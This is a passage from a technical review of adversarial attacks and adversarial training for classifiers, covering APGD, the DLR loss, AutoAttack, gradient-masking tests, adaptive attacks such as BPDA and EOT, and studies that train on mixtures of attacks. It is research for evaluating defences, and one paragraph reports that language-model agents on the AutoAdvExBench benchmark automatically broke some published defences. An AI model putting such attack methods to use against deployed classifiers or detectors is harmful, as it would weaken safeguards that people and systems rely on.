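With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Progress has stalled if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the algorithm kept the step size at the previous checkpoint and has found no higher loss since. At least 17 of the first 22 steps must therefore raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. The algorithm explores the allowed region with long early steps, then refines the best point found with shorter ones.

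Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best.

#### A loss that confidence can't switch off

The second attack runs APGD on a different loss. Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

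$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is almost certain of the true label, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. A model can become this confident without becoming more robust. For example, if its logits are 10, 6 and 2, with the true label first, the loss is about 0.018. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it makes the probabilities of the wrong labels so small that a computer normally rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and gives I-FGSM, MIM and PGD no direction in which to change the input.

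Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{a_1 - a_3},$$

where w is the highest logit of any wrong label, and a₁ and a₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. In the example it is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive when the model gives a wrong label.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label at a time. It tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form lowered accuracy more than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by more than 12 points.

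Changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy more than changing its steps. With cross-entropy, average accuracy over the 43 models was 54.8% under the best standard version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. With the untargeted DLR loss, accuracy under APGD fell to 48.5%. Some of those models had masked gradients, which exaggerates the benefit of a new loss. Still, I-FGSM, MIM and PGD vary the steps and keep the same loss, which by this measure is less effective than varying the loss.

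#### FAB and Square

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the true label and a target label as flat. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of the loss, and often works on models with masked gradients.

Square changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, judging only by the model's output scores, so misleading gradients have no effect on it. Square tied with or beat the three gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. On the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of APGD reduced it to 90.6%. These results suggest at least mild gradient masking on MNIST, even after good adversarial training.

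APGD and FAB take 100 steps per run. An image that survives everything therefore goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries by Square.

#### What the four attacks found

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for six defences at a budget of about 8/255, with the plain mean over the four attacks for comparison. The "level sets" defence controls the shape of the decision boundary, and "k-winners-take-all" keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. The last row is for a network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy and no adversarial training.

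| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Level sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
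| Restricted hidden space | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Replacement loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |

Level sets rank first by average accuracy and PGD training third, but PGD training ranks first by worst-case accuracy. The last network has an average accuracy of 31.3%, even though one attack fools it on every image. With bilateral adversarial training, worst-case accuracy is nearly two points lower than accuracy under the strongest single attack, because the attacks don't all fool the network on the same images.

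For all but one of 49 models, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

AutoAttack's first component, APGD with cross-entropy, closely resembles PGD and MIM because it takes projected sign steps with momentum on the training loss. The other three components are therefore better held-out attacks for a model trained on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD.

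### Attacks adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum. A serious attacker would study the defence and design an attack for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Two standard adaptations repair the gradient. If a defence first passes the image through a non-differentiable cleaning step c, with c(x) close to x, the attacker can run the model normally but treat c as the identity when computing gradients:

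$$\nabla_x f(c(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=c(x)} .$$

This is the simplest case of the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used such techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on unusable gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on unusable gradients.

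By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and usually used ordinary gradient descent on a better loss. They also found that combining some defences with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

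One of the thirteen defences was k-winners-take-all. Its paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, lists 7.4% after 30 restarts of the Square attack. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different, adversarially trained model with the same defence.

A classifier trained on a mixture of attacks is usually an ordinary network with no input-cleaning step and no randomness, so attacking it doesn't require BPDA or EOT. Adapting the attack then mostly means trying other losses, targets, step sizes and starting points, and transferring perturbations from similar models.

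Language-model agents can now automate some attacks on published defences, so the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code of published defences and asked them to produce working attacks. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the real-world defences. In the later conference version, several agents together broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of a set of simplified exercises. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so the figures are probably well below what is possible now. The benchmark includes few variants of adversarial training, on the grounds that their differences matter for training but not to an attacker.

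### Tests for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients mislead attacks. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked all five on one CIFAR-10 model.

| Comparison | Sign of masking | Accuracy of this model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 1 step and with 40 | one step does more damage | 76.8% and 44.8% |
| 40-step PGD from another model and from its own gradients | the transfer attack does more damage | 70.1% and 44.8% |
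| A practically unlimited budget | some images survive | 0% |
| 100,000 random points around each image that survived PGD | some points fool the model | none did |
| Budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 (out of 255) | accuracy stops falling | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1% |

The model passed these tests, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 39.4%, more than five points lower than under 40-step PGD, so passing them doesn't make a weak attack adequate.

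An iterative attack should lower the model's accuracy clearly more with many steps than with one. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading. The attack should also run until its effect levels off, so if doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the attack was too short. Carlini and colleagues suggest that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1.

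A network with catastrophic overfitting passes the first test, since PGD does far more damage to it than FGSM. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore adds another sign of masking, a large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger ones. The one-step attack has to use the full budget, because otherwise the gap may only reflect its smaller perturbation. The paper also compares white-box attacks with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, and finds masking in networks trained on one-step attacks at 16/255.

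A transfer attack can reveal gradient masking even when it is weaker overall. RobustBench lists a network with a "neural ODE" block, built on top of another robust network, that kept 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Perturbations transferred from the underlying network fooled it on some of the images where AutoAttack had failed, lowering its worst-case accuracy to 64.2%. It therefore helps to compare attacks image by image. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails.

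Random noise is the weakest of these checks. If one perturbation in a billion fools the model, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

A defence that passes all five tests may still be masking gradients, as Athalye and colleagues themselves cautioned. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the signs of masking, but most of its apparent robustness disappeared under EOT. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that Li and colleagues also found masking in models trained with TRADES, a more common defence, under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight.

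### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

AutoAttack gives one accuracy figure at one budget. In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, proposed measuring accuracy at every budget at once with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If the smallest perturbation that any attack finds for image x has size d(x), then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{the share of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

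is the worst-case accuracy at budget ε. Images that the model gets wrong without an attack have d(x) = 0.

One study started with a pool of attacks and added random restarts and targeted runs. Running the whole pool gives the lowest robustness curve, called the attack frontier, but takes a lot of computation, so the researchers built smaller ensembles with a greedy algorithm. The algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that most reduces the gap to the frontier per extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The researchers chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

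The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The first results column covers the whole curve, and the other two cover the usual test budget for each norm.

| Norm | Whole curve: models where the ensemble was at least as strong | Usual budget: models where it was at least as strong | Mean difference at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower accuracy |
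| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower accuracy |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher accuracy |

In the norm that I-FGSM, MIM and PGD normally use, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual budget. It also needed fewer queries there, between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the model. The whole-curve comparison may favor the ensembles somewhat, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. This overstates the remaining accuracy wherever the true curve lies below the line.

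The makeup of the L-infinity ensemble is relevant to whether mixing attacks is useful. The algorithm could choose among three attack methods, one of them with two losses. It allocated 8,700 of its 12,000 queries to random restarts and 7,500 to a minimum-norm version of APGD (the two counts overlap). Once the ensemble contained a few different attacks, trying new starting points was mostly a better use of queries than anything else in the pool. The algorithm chose these attacks to test finished models, so the result may not hold for training.

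The curves also show how much a ranking of models depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places across L-infinity budgets. A mixture that weakens training could do better than PGD at small budgets and worse at 8/255, and a test at one budget would show only one of these results.

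The pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fairly test defences that mask gradients, so a tester would still need a gradient-free attack such as Square.

### Where the leaderboards stand

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* confirmed in September 2026 that AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.0% robust accuracy and 87.1% clean accuracy.

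RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy found. The second-placed model adds an operation called MeanSparse to the first-placed model. Its accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but APGD with BPDA reduced that to 73.1%.

Papers often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as too weak to matter, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. The difference is harmless when every model gets the same shortened test, but it could make a new method look slightly better than it is if the baseline figure came from the leaderboard.

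*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer leaderboard, measures both a model's accuracy under attack and how likely it is to stay correct under random perturbations. Across 229 models, adversarial training usually improved both measures but reduced clean accuracy. The random-perturbation measure suits applications that can tolerate rare failures, but a model can score high on it even if an attacker can succeed on every image.

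### A protocol for testing attack mixtures

An experiment that could show a benefit from mixing I-FGSM, MIM and PGD would need roughly these steps:

1. Train the mixture and a PGD baseline with the same number of attack gradients per image, and keep the network, budget, step size, number of epochs and share of clean images the same.
2. Train each version with several random seeds, and choose every checkpoint by the same rule on images outside the test set.
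3. Fix the test attacks in advance and include some that neither version trained on, such as targeted APGD with the DLR loss, FAB and Square. Add perturbations transferred from the mixture to the baseline and from the baseline to the mixture.
4. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack and worst-case accuracy over all of them, preferably at several budgets.
5. Run the tests for gradient masking on both versions, and adapt the attacks if anything looks wrong.

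The seeds matter because the expected gains are small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports standard deviations of about 0.3 points over three seeds for two fast training methods under AutoAttack at 8/255. At that level, a difference between methods would have to be about 0.75 points to be significant in a standard t-test with three runs per method, or about 0.5 points with five. At 12/255 one of the methods varied by 0.7 points, so larger budgets may need more runs.

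Clean accuracy matters because training on a mixture of attacks can increase robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, or the reverse. Training with PGD alone at a slightly different perturbation budget can have the same effect. A few extra PGD baselines, trained at budgets such as 7/255 and 9/255 but tested at 8/255 like the other models, would show which combinations of clean and worst-case accuracy PGD alone can reach. If the mixture only matches one of those combinations, the same result could have been reached by changing the budget and training with PGD alone.

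## What experiments with mixed attacks show

None of the closest studies trains the same network separately on I-FGSM, MIM, PGD and a mixture of all three with equal computation, so they give only indirect evidence about that mixture. Most mix other attacks, some on network traffic or Android apps instead of images, and a few vary a single attack.

### Familiar attacks and stored examples

The most systematic comparison comes from deepfake detection. Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors to label images of faces as real or manipulated, using FaceForensics++, a dataset of real videos and fakes made with four methods. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, a four-step attack on such detectors that finds its perturbation by making random changes to an image's frequencies. All three had a budget of 9/255. PGD took only four steps, each of 4/255, from a random start.

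Adversarial images made up 20% of the training images regardless of how many attacks were used. Each attack therefore provided 20% of the images when used alone, 10% in a pair, and 6.7% in the full mixture. Keeping this share fixed is a sound choice because the mixtures don't get more adversarial data than the single attacks.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five detectors. The test perturbations came from the original, clean-trained detector of the same architecture.

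| Training attack | PGD | FGSM | FPBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% | 20.2% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% | 28.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

PGD training lowers the average from 85.7% to 20.2%, and the full mixture lowers it to 1.1%. But every detector, including those trained on a single attack, resists its own training attack almost perfectly. The mixture has the lowest average because only it includes all three test attacks. Serrano and colleagues also explain the 1.1% this way.

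The very low success rates on familiar attacks raise another doubt. After PGD training, the detectors' average AUC on clean images was 95.5%. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image.) That AUC implies that the error rates on real and fake images average at least about 2%. Yet the same detectors mislabelled only 0.1% of the images attacked with PGD. Unless the attacked images were an easier selection, the detectors did better on them than on clean images.

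Label leaking could explain this. With two classes and a fixed source model, the direction of the perturbation reveals the true label, so the 1.1% may partly reflect how well the detectors recognise stored perturbations.

Adversarial training did little harm on clean images. The average AUC was 95.4% without it and 95.1% with the full mixture.

### Attacks left out of training

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on pairs of attacks and tested them on the third. They found that each attack succeeded more often against detectors trained without it than against those trained on the full mixture. This is unsurprising, since the detectors resist familiar attacks well. The detailed results also allow a more useful comparison between training on each pair and training on either of its attacks alone.

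| Held-out attack | No adversarial training | Training on one other attack | Training on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | FGSM: 50.6%; FPBA: 52.3% | 29.7% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | PGD: 31.1%; FPBA: 32.1% | 29.7% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | PGD: 29.5%; FGSM: 43.4% | 35.7% |

In the first row, training on FGSM and FPBA together cut PGD's success rate to 29.7%, about 21 points lower than training on either alone, with the same total number of adversarial images. This is the study's best evidence that training on two different attacks can give a model robustness that it wouldn't get from either alone.

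The other two rows are more relevant to someone who already trains on PGD. Adding FPBA to PGD lowered FGSM's success rate by only 1.4 points. Adding FGSM to PGD raised FPBA's success rate by about six points, perhaps because the FGSM images replaced half of the more useful PGD images. I-FGSM and MIM are stronger than FGSM, so they might do less harm, but their images would also replace PGD images.

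A six-point difference may not mean much here, because results varied widely between detectors. After FGSM training, PGD fooled the SRM detector on 7.9% of images and RECCE on 72.0%. Serrano and colleagues report the pairs only as averages over all five detectors, so one or two of them could account for the gap.

Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained network intrusion classifiers on two of the three attacks, PGD and MIM, together with JSMA, which changes the most influential features first. They held out FGSM. They computed the perturbations on a small neural network and used them with other kinds of classifier, so these are also transfer attacks. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers combined: a decision tree, a random forest, nearest neighbours and logistic regression.

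| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, FGSM | Mixture, clean | Mixture, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 80% | 65% | 93% | 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 73% | 52% | 85% | 78% |
| CICIDS17 | 99.8% | 82.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These are large gains against an attack that was not used in training. But FGSM is a one-step relative of PGD and MIM and is usually weaker, so it is an easy held-out attack. Haroon and Ali also didn't train on PGD or MIM alone, so the gains could come from either of them. Not every classifier benefited. On CICIDS17, the accuracy of naive Bayes, which was not part of the combination, fell from 80.3% to 58.2% under FGSM.

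The clean results are harder to accept, because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but here it raised it by 13 points on NSL-KDD and 12 on UNSW-NB15. Haroon and Ali's description of their method suggests that they made the adversarial examples, including those for training, from the test records. If so, the classifiers were trained on slightly altered copies of the records they were later tested on. That would explain the rise in clean accuracy, and it would mean the results don't show how well the mixture works on new traffic.

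### More source models and a second dataset

Serrano and colleagues also varied the source of the training perturbations, which came only from the detector's own architecture in some runs and from several architectures in others. The table shows the average success of the three attacks. "Own" and "other" describe the architecture that supplied the test perturbations, and the last two columns are for images from Celeb-DF-V2, a dataset the detectors had not trained on.

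| Training examples | Own | Other | New dataset, own | New dataset, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adding source models to PGD training worked better against perturbations from other architectures than adding attacks did. The extra source models cut the perturbations' success rate from 34.2% to 14.4%, while the three-attack mixture cut it to 20.1%. This agrees with the view that diversity should come from source models, as in ensemble adversarial training. But the comparison is somewhat unfair. The test perturbations came from the same five original detectors that supplied the training examples,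 so detectors trained on several sources had already been trained on most of the test sources. A fairer test would hold out an architecture, just as the experiments with pairs of attacks held out an attack.

Varying both the attacks and the sources gave the best result against other architectures, 6.2%, but did worse than the three-attack mixture against the detector's own architecture. Dilution is again a likely reason. If the adversarial images were split equally among three attacks and five sources, each combination supplied only about 1.3% of the training set.

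These results did not carry over well to the second dataset. Training on the three-attack mixture raised the attacks' average success rate there from 53.0% to 59.1%, and to 60.8% for perturbations from other architectures. Training on any pair of attacks also left the detectors more vulnerable to the held-out attack than they had been without adversarial training. When FPBA was held out, its success rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1%. Yet the mixture improved the detectors' AUC on clean images from this dataset from 79.8% to 82.1%, so they had not simply become worse at the task. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the perturbations in the training data.

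The figures for the second dataset need some caution. When source and target had the same architecture, PGD fooled the undefended detectors on only 65.1% of these images, compared with 99.6% of images from the first dataset. By the study's description, source and target were the same network in these tests, so something in the new images or their preparation probably weakened the attacks. Random guessing would mislabel half of the images, so most of the rates in those two columns are fairly close to chance.

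### Four ways to search one space

The mixture closest in logic to I-FGSM, MIM and PGD comes from malware detection. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) trained small neural networks to recognise malicious Android apps from 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. An attacker may add many features and hide some others, as long as the app still does its damage. The same set of permitted changes is the only limit on every gradient-based attack; there is no small budget like ε.

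Li and Li's mixture used MAX on four versions of PGD, which differ in how they take a step. The L1 version changes one feature at a time, the L2 and L-infinity versions spread each step over many features, and the fourth uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size and includes momentum. All four search the same space for the highest loss. Li and Li compared the mixture with two networks trained on single attacks, one on an I-FGSM variant with L-infinity steps and the other on the Adam version. The training loss of all three networks also included clean apps.

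The next table gives the share of 800 malicious apps that each network still detected. "Strongest of four" tries four attacks on each app and keeps the most damaging result. "Repeated" does this up to five times, each time starting from the result kept in the previous round.

| Dataset | Test attack | I-FGSM variant | Adam version | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PGD, L1 steps | 41.5% | 49.0% | 90.1% |
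| Drebin | PGD, L-infinity steps | 48.8% | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Drebin | Strongest of four | 30.1% | 45.0% | 71.1% |
| Drebin | Strongest of four, repeated | 22.8% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| Androzoo | PGD, L1 steps | 37.9% | 26.0% | 89.9% |
| Androzoo | PGD, L-infinity steps | 97.8% | 78.3% | 52.4% |
| Androzoo | Strongest of four | 37.3% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| Androzoo | Strongest of four, repeated | 36.0% | 25.8% | 29.8% |

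On Drebin, training on the mixture is clearly better. On Androzoo, it gains five points against the strongest of the four attacks but loses six when the attacker repeatedly selects the strongest attack. The network trained on the mixture did better than both single-attack networks against 19 of the 26 test attacks on Drebin and 21 on Androzoo. Several of these attacks work very differently from PGD. One makes a malicious app resemble one of 30 harmless ones. On Androzoo, the network trained on the mixture detected 22.9% of the apps altered this way, while neither of the other two detected more than 2.8%.

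In the L-infinity row for Androzoo, training on the I-FGSM variant alone surprisingly gave 97.8% and the mixture only 52.4%, although the mixture included an L-infinity attack. MAX is guaranteed to train on a loss at least as high as any single attack's in one update, but this guarantee does not extend to the network produced after 150 epochs. Li and Li think that the network trained on the mixture had to learn to resist four attacks, while the other could specialise in one. Another possible reason is that MAX uses an L-infinity example only when it has the highest loss, so the network may have trained on few of them. The test attack also ran for up to 1,000 steps, ten times as many as in training.

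The mixture also used more computation. Its four attacks take up to 350 gradients per malicious app, compared with 100 for each of the single attacks. Li and Li also didn't train a network on L1 steps alone, which may be the most serious gap in the design. Many of the mixture's largest gains were against attacks that change one feature at a time, and neither single-attack network had trained on such attacks. A network trained only on L1 steps might have achieved most of those gains with a seventh as many gradients.

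A third problem is that the test includes only malicious apps, so a detector that labelled every app malicious would score 100%. On Drebin, the detector trained on the mixture raised false alarms on 3.7% of harmless apps, compared with 0.3% for ordinary training and between 1.5% and 2.5% for the single attacks. On Androzoo its rate was 2.1%, and the others were all below 1%. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from a greater tendency to label any app malicious. Adjusting each detector's threshold until all of them had the same false-alarm rate could separate this tendency from real robustness.

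Li and Li also trained a combination of several networks on the mixture. Under the repeated attack, this raised detection on Androzoo from 29.8% to 59.6% but lowered it on Drebin from 65.1% to 38.3%. Combining networks therefore does not reliably strengthen a defense trained on a mixture of attacks.

### Mixtures on CIFAR-10

In *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues report the strongest result on ordinary images in favour of mixing attacks. Their method, Various Attacks, divides training into phases with progressively stronger attacks. Within a phase, the attacks rotate so that each is used on every class of image. The last rotation pairs the strongest attacks with the classes that are easiest to attack, using losses measured before training.

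Researchers compared a large network trained on mixed attacks with several other methods, some of which they retrained using the original code. GAIRAT gives more weight to training images that are easier to attack, and curriculum training makes a single attack gradually stronger. LAS-AT, a 2022 method, uses a second network to choose the attack's settings during training. All the tests in the table use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

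| Training | Clean | FGSM | MIM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 86.9% | 57.8% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| GAIRAT | 85.7% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 58.6% | 42.5% |
| Curriculum | 89.9% | 78.6% | 3.8% | 40.3% | 0.1% |
| LAS-AT | 87.3% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Various Attacks | 91.2% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 68.7% | 55.7% |

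Various Attacks beat PGD training by 7.4 points under AutoAttack and by 4.3 points on clean images, which would be a strong argument for mixing attacks if the mixture caused the gains. On CIFAR-100, however, the advantage under AutoAttack was only one point (25.9% versus 24.9%).

The CIFAR-10 gain is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't list all the training attacks, and it allows each one its own perturbation budget, so the mixture may have trained on larger perturbations than the PGD baseline. It also describes two different learning-rate schedules and doesn't match the number of gradients computed for the mixture and the baseline. The role of the classes is unclear too, because the published algorithm picks one attack for a whole batch according to the batch's "average" class. With batches of 128 images from ten classes, this may be little more than choosing an attack at random.

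One-step FGSM lowered the accuracy of the Various Attacks network more than 20 steps of PGD did, which suggests gradient masking. Its accuracy was also 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the gap for the PGD-trained network was only about three points. The AutoAttack figure of 55.7% is therefore the one to rely on, although the paper's version of AutoAttack replaces APGD on cross-entropy loss with a second attack on the DLR loss.

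To choose their training attacks, Khamaiseh and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100 for each candidate, one with the attack and one without it. Including MIM or the Carlini–Wagner attack raised both clean and robust accuracy, while including FGSM lowered both considerably. MIM was tested as part of a larger set of attacks, though, and probably in only one run. They also warn against combining attacks that perturb images in similar ways and recommend attacks that differ in their norm, their loss or their use of randomness, which makes I-FGSM and PGD a poor pair by that standard.

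Mixing the attacks didn't remove the need to choose the length of training carefully. On CIFAR-100, a run of 140 epochs ended with lower clean and robust accuracy than one of 70 epochs, and 110 epochs gave the best results. Robust overfitting could produce this pattern. Early stopping is awkward here because the training schedule puts the strongest attacks last.

The row for PGD training is more directly relevant to I-FGSM, MIM and PGD. A network trained on PGD alone had 51.7% accuracy under PGD and 51.1% under MIM. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.8% and 27.5%. These gaps are about as small as those Song and colleagues found, so MIM again exposed no weakness left by PGD training.

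MIM was much more revealing on the curriculum-trained network, where it cut accuracy to 3.8% while 20-step PGD left it at 40.3%. AutoAttack confirmed that this network had almost no robustness. MIM can therefore be a useful extra test when gradient masking makes PGD overestimate robustness, but PGD training done well does not normally produce a network with masked gradients.

#### Nine networks trained on FGSM and PGD

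Meymani and Razavi-Far's mixture uses nine copies of ResNet-18. They first trained one copy on clean images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images, and then trained all nine together on batches containing all three kinds. A small separate network takes the image as input and sets the weight of each copy's output. Full training took about 240 GPU-hours. The table compares the result with single copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

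| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps, 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary | 92.4% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| One network, FGSM | 89.2% | 48.4% | 58.7% | 58.0% |
| One network, PGD | 88.0% | 41.5% | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| Nine networks, FGSM and PGD | 91.2% | 74.8% | 65.5% | 64.2% |

The mixture gained about six points under the strongest PGD attack and also improved clean accuracy. But it had nine times as many networks as the baselines, and Meymani and Razavi-Far didn't train nine networks on PGD alone. They say testing the parts of their design separately would have taken too much computation. The gain could therefore come from the extra networks, the weighting, or the additional training.

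The PGD test also seems weak. An ordinary network kept 37% accuracy under it, whereas the one Khamaiseh and colleagues tested kept none at the same budget of 8/255. More tellingly, FGSM at the slightly smaller budget of 0.03 reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 41.5%, while 100 steps of PGD with restarts left it at 58.1%. A working PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM with a smaller budget. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that their system doesn't mask gradients because accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, but that pattern doesn't rule out a fault that weakens every PGD run.

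The system did especially well at large FGSM budgets. At ε = 0.09 it kept 41.2% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the FGSM-trained network. This gap may come mainly from the training budgets, because the system trained on values of ε up to 0.09 and the FGSM-trained network only on 0.03. Clean images also made up half of the baselines' training data but a third of the system's. No test used an attack from outside the PGD family.

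### Variety within one attack

Training can also get variety from a single attack by changing its settings, as LAS-AT learns to do. In tests by Khamaiseh and colleagues, LAS-AT had 53.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 4.7 points more than plain PGD training. That is well over half of the gain from Various Attacks. On CIFAR-100, however, LAS-AT had 22.0% accuracy and PGD training had 24.9%. Each method ran with its own recommended settings, so the learned attack settings may not have caused either difference.

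Curriculum training failed almost completely in the same tests, which suggests that changing an attack's strength is not enough by itself. Its accuracy was high under FGSM but very low under MIM and AutoAttack. This looks much like catastrophic overfitting, though Khamaiseh and colleagues don't say which attack they strengthened.

*Batch-in-Batch* varies the random starting points instead. It divides the range from −ε to ε into as many equal intervals as there are copies of an image. For each pixel value, the copies draw their starts from different intervals, assigned in random order. With ε = 8 and four copies, one copy starts a given pixel between −8 and −4, another between −4 and 0, and so on. This prevents all four starts for that pixel from falling close together, as they can with independent draws.

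The method's "greedy" selection rule keeps every copy that fools the current model and drops the rest. The "checkpoint" rule keeps one copy per image, the one with the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, starting from ordinary ten-step PGD training.

| Dataset | Network | Plain PGD | Checkpoint rule | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
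| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 48.4% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28-10 | 46.3% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| SVHN | PreActResNet18 | 53.1% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 25.6% | 28.3% | 23.5% |

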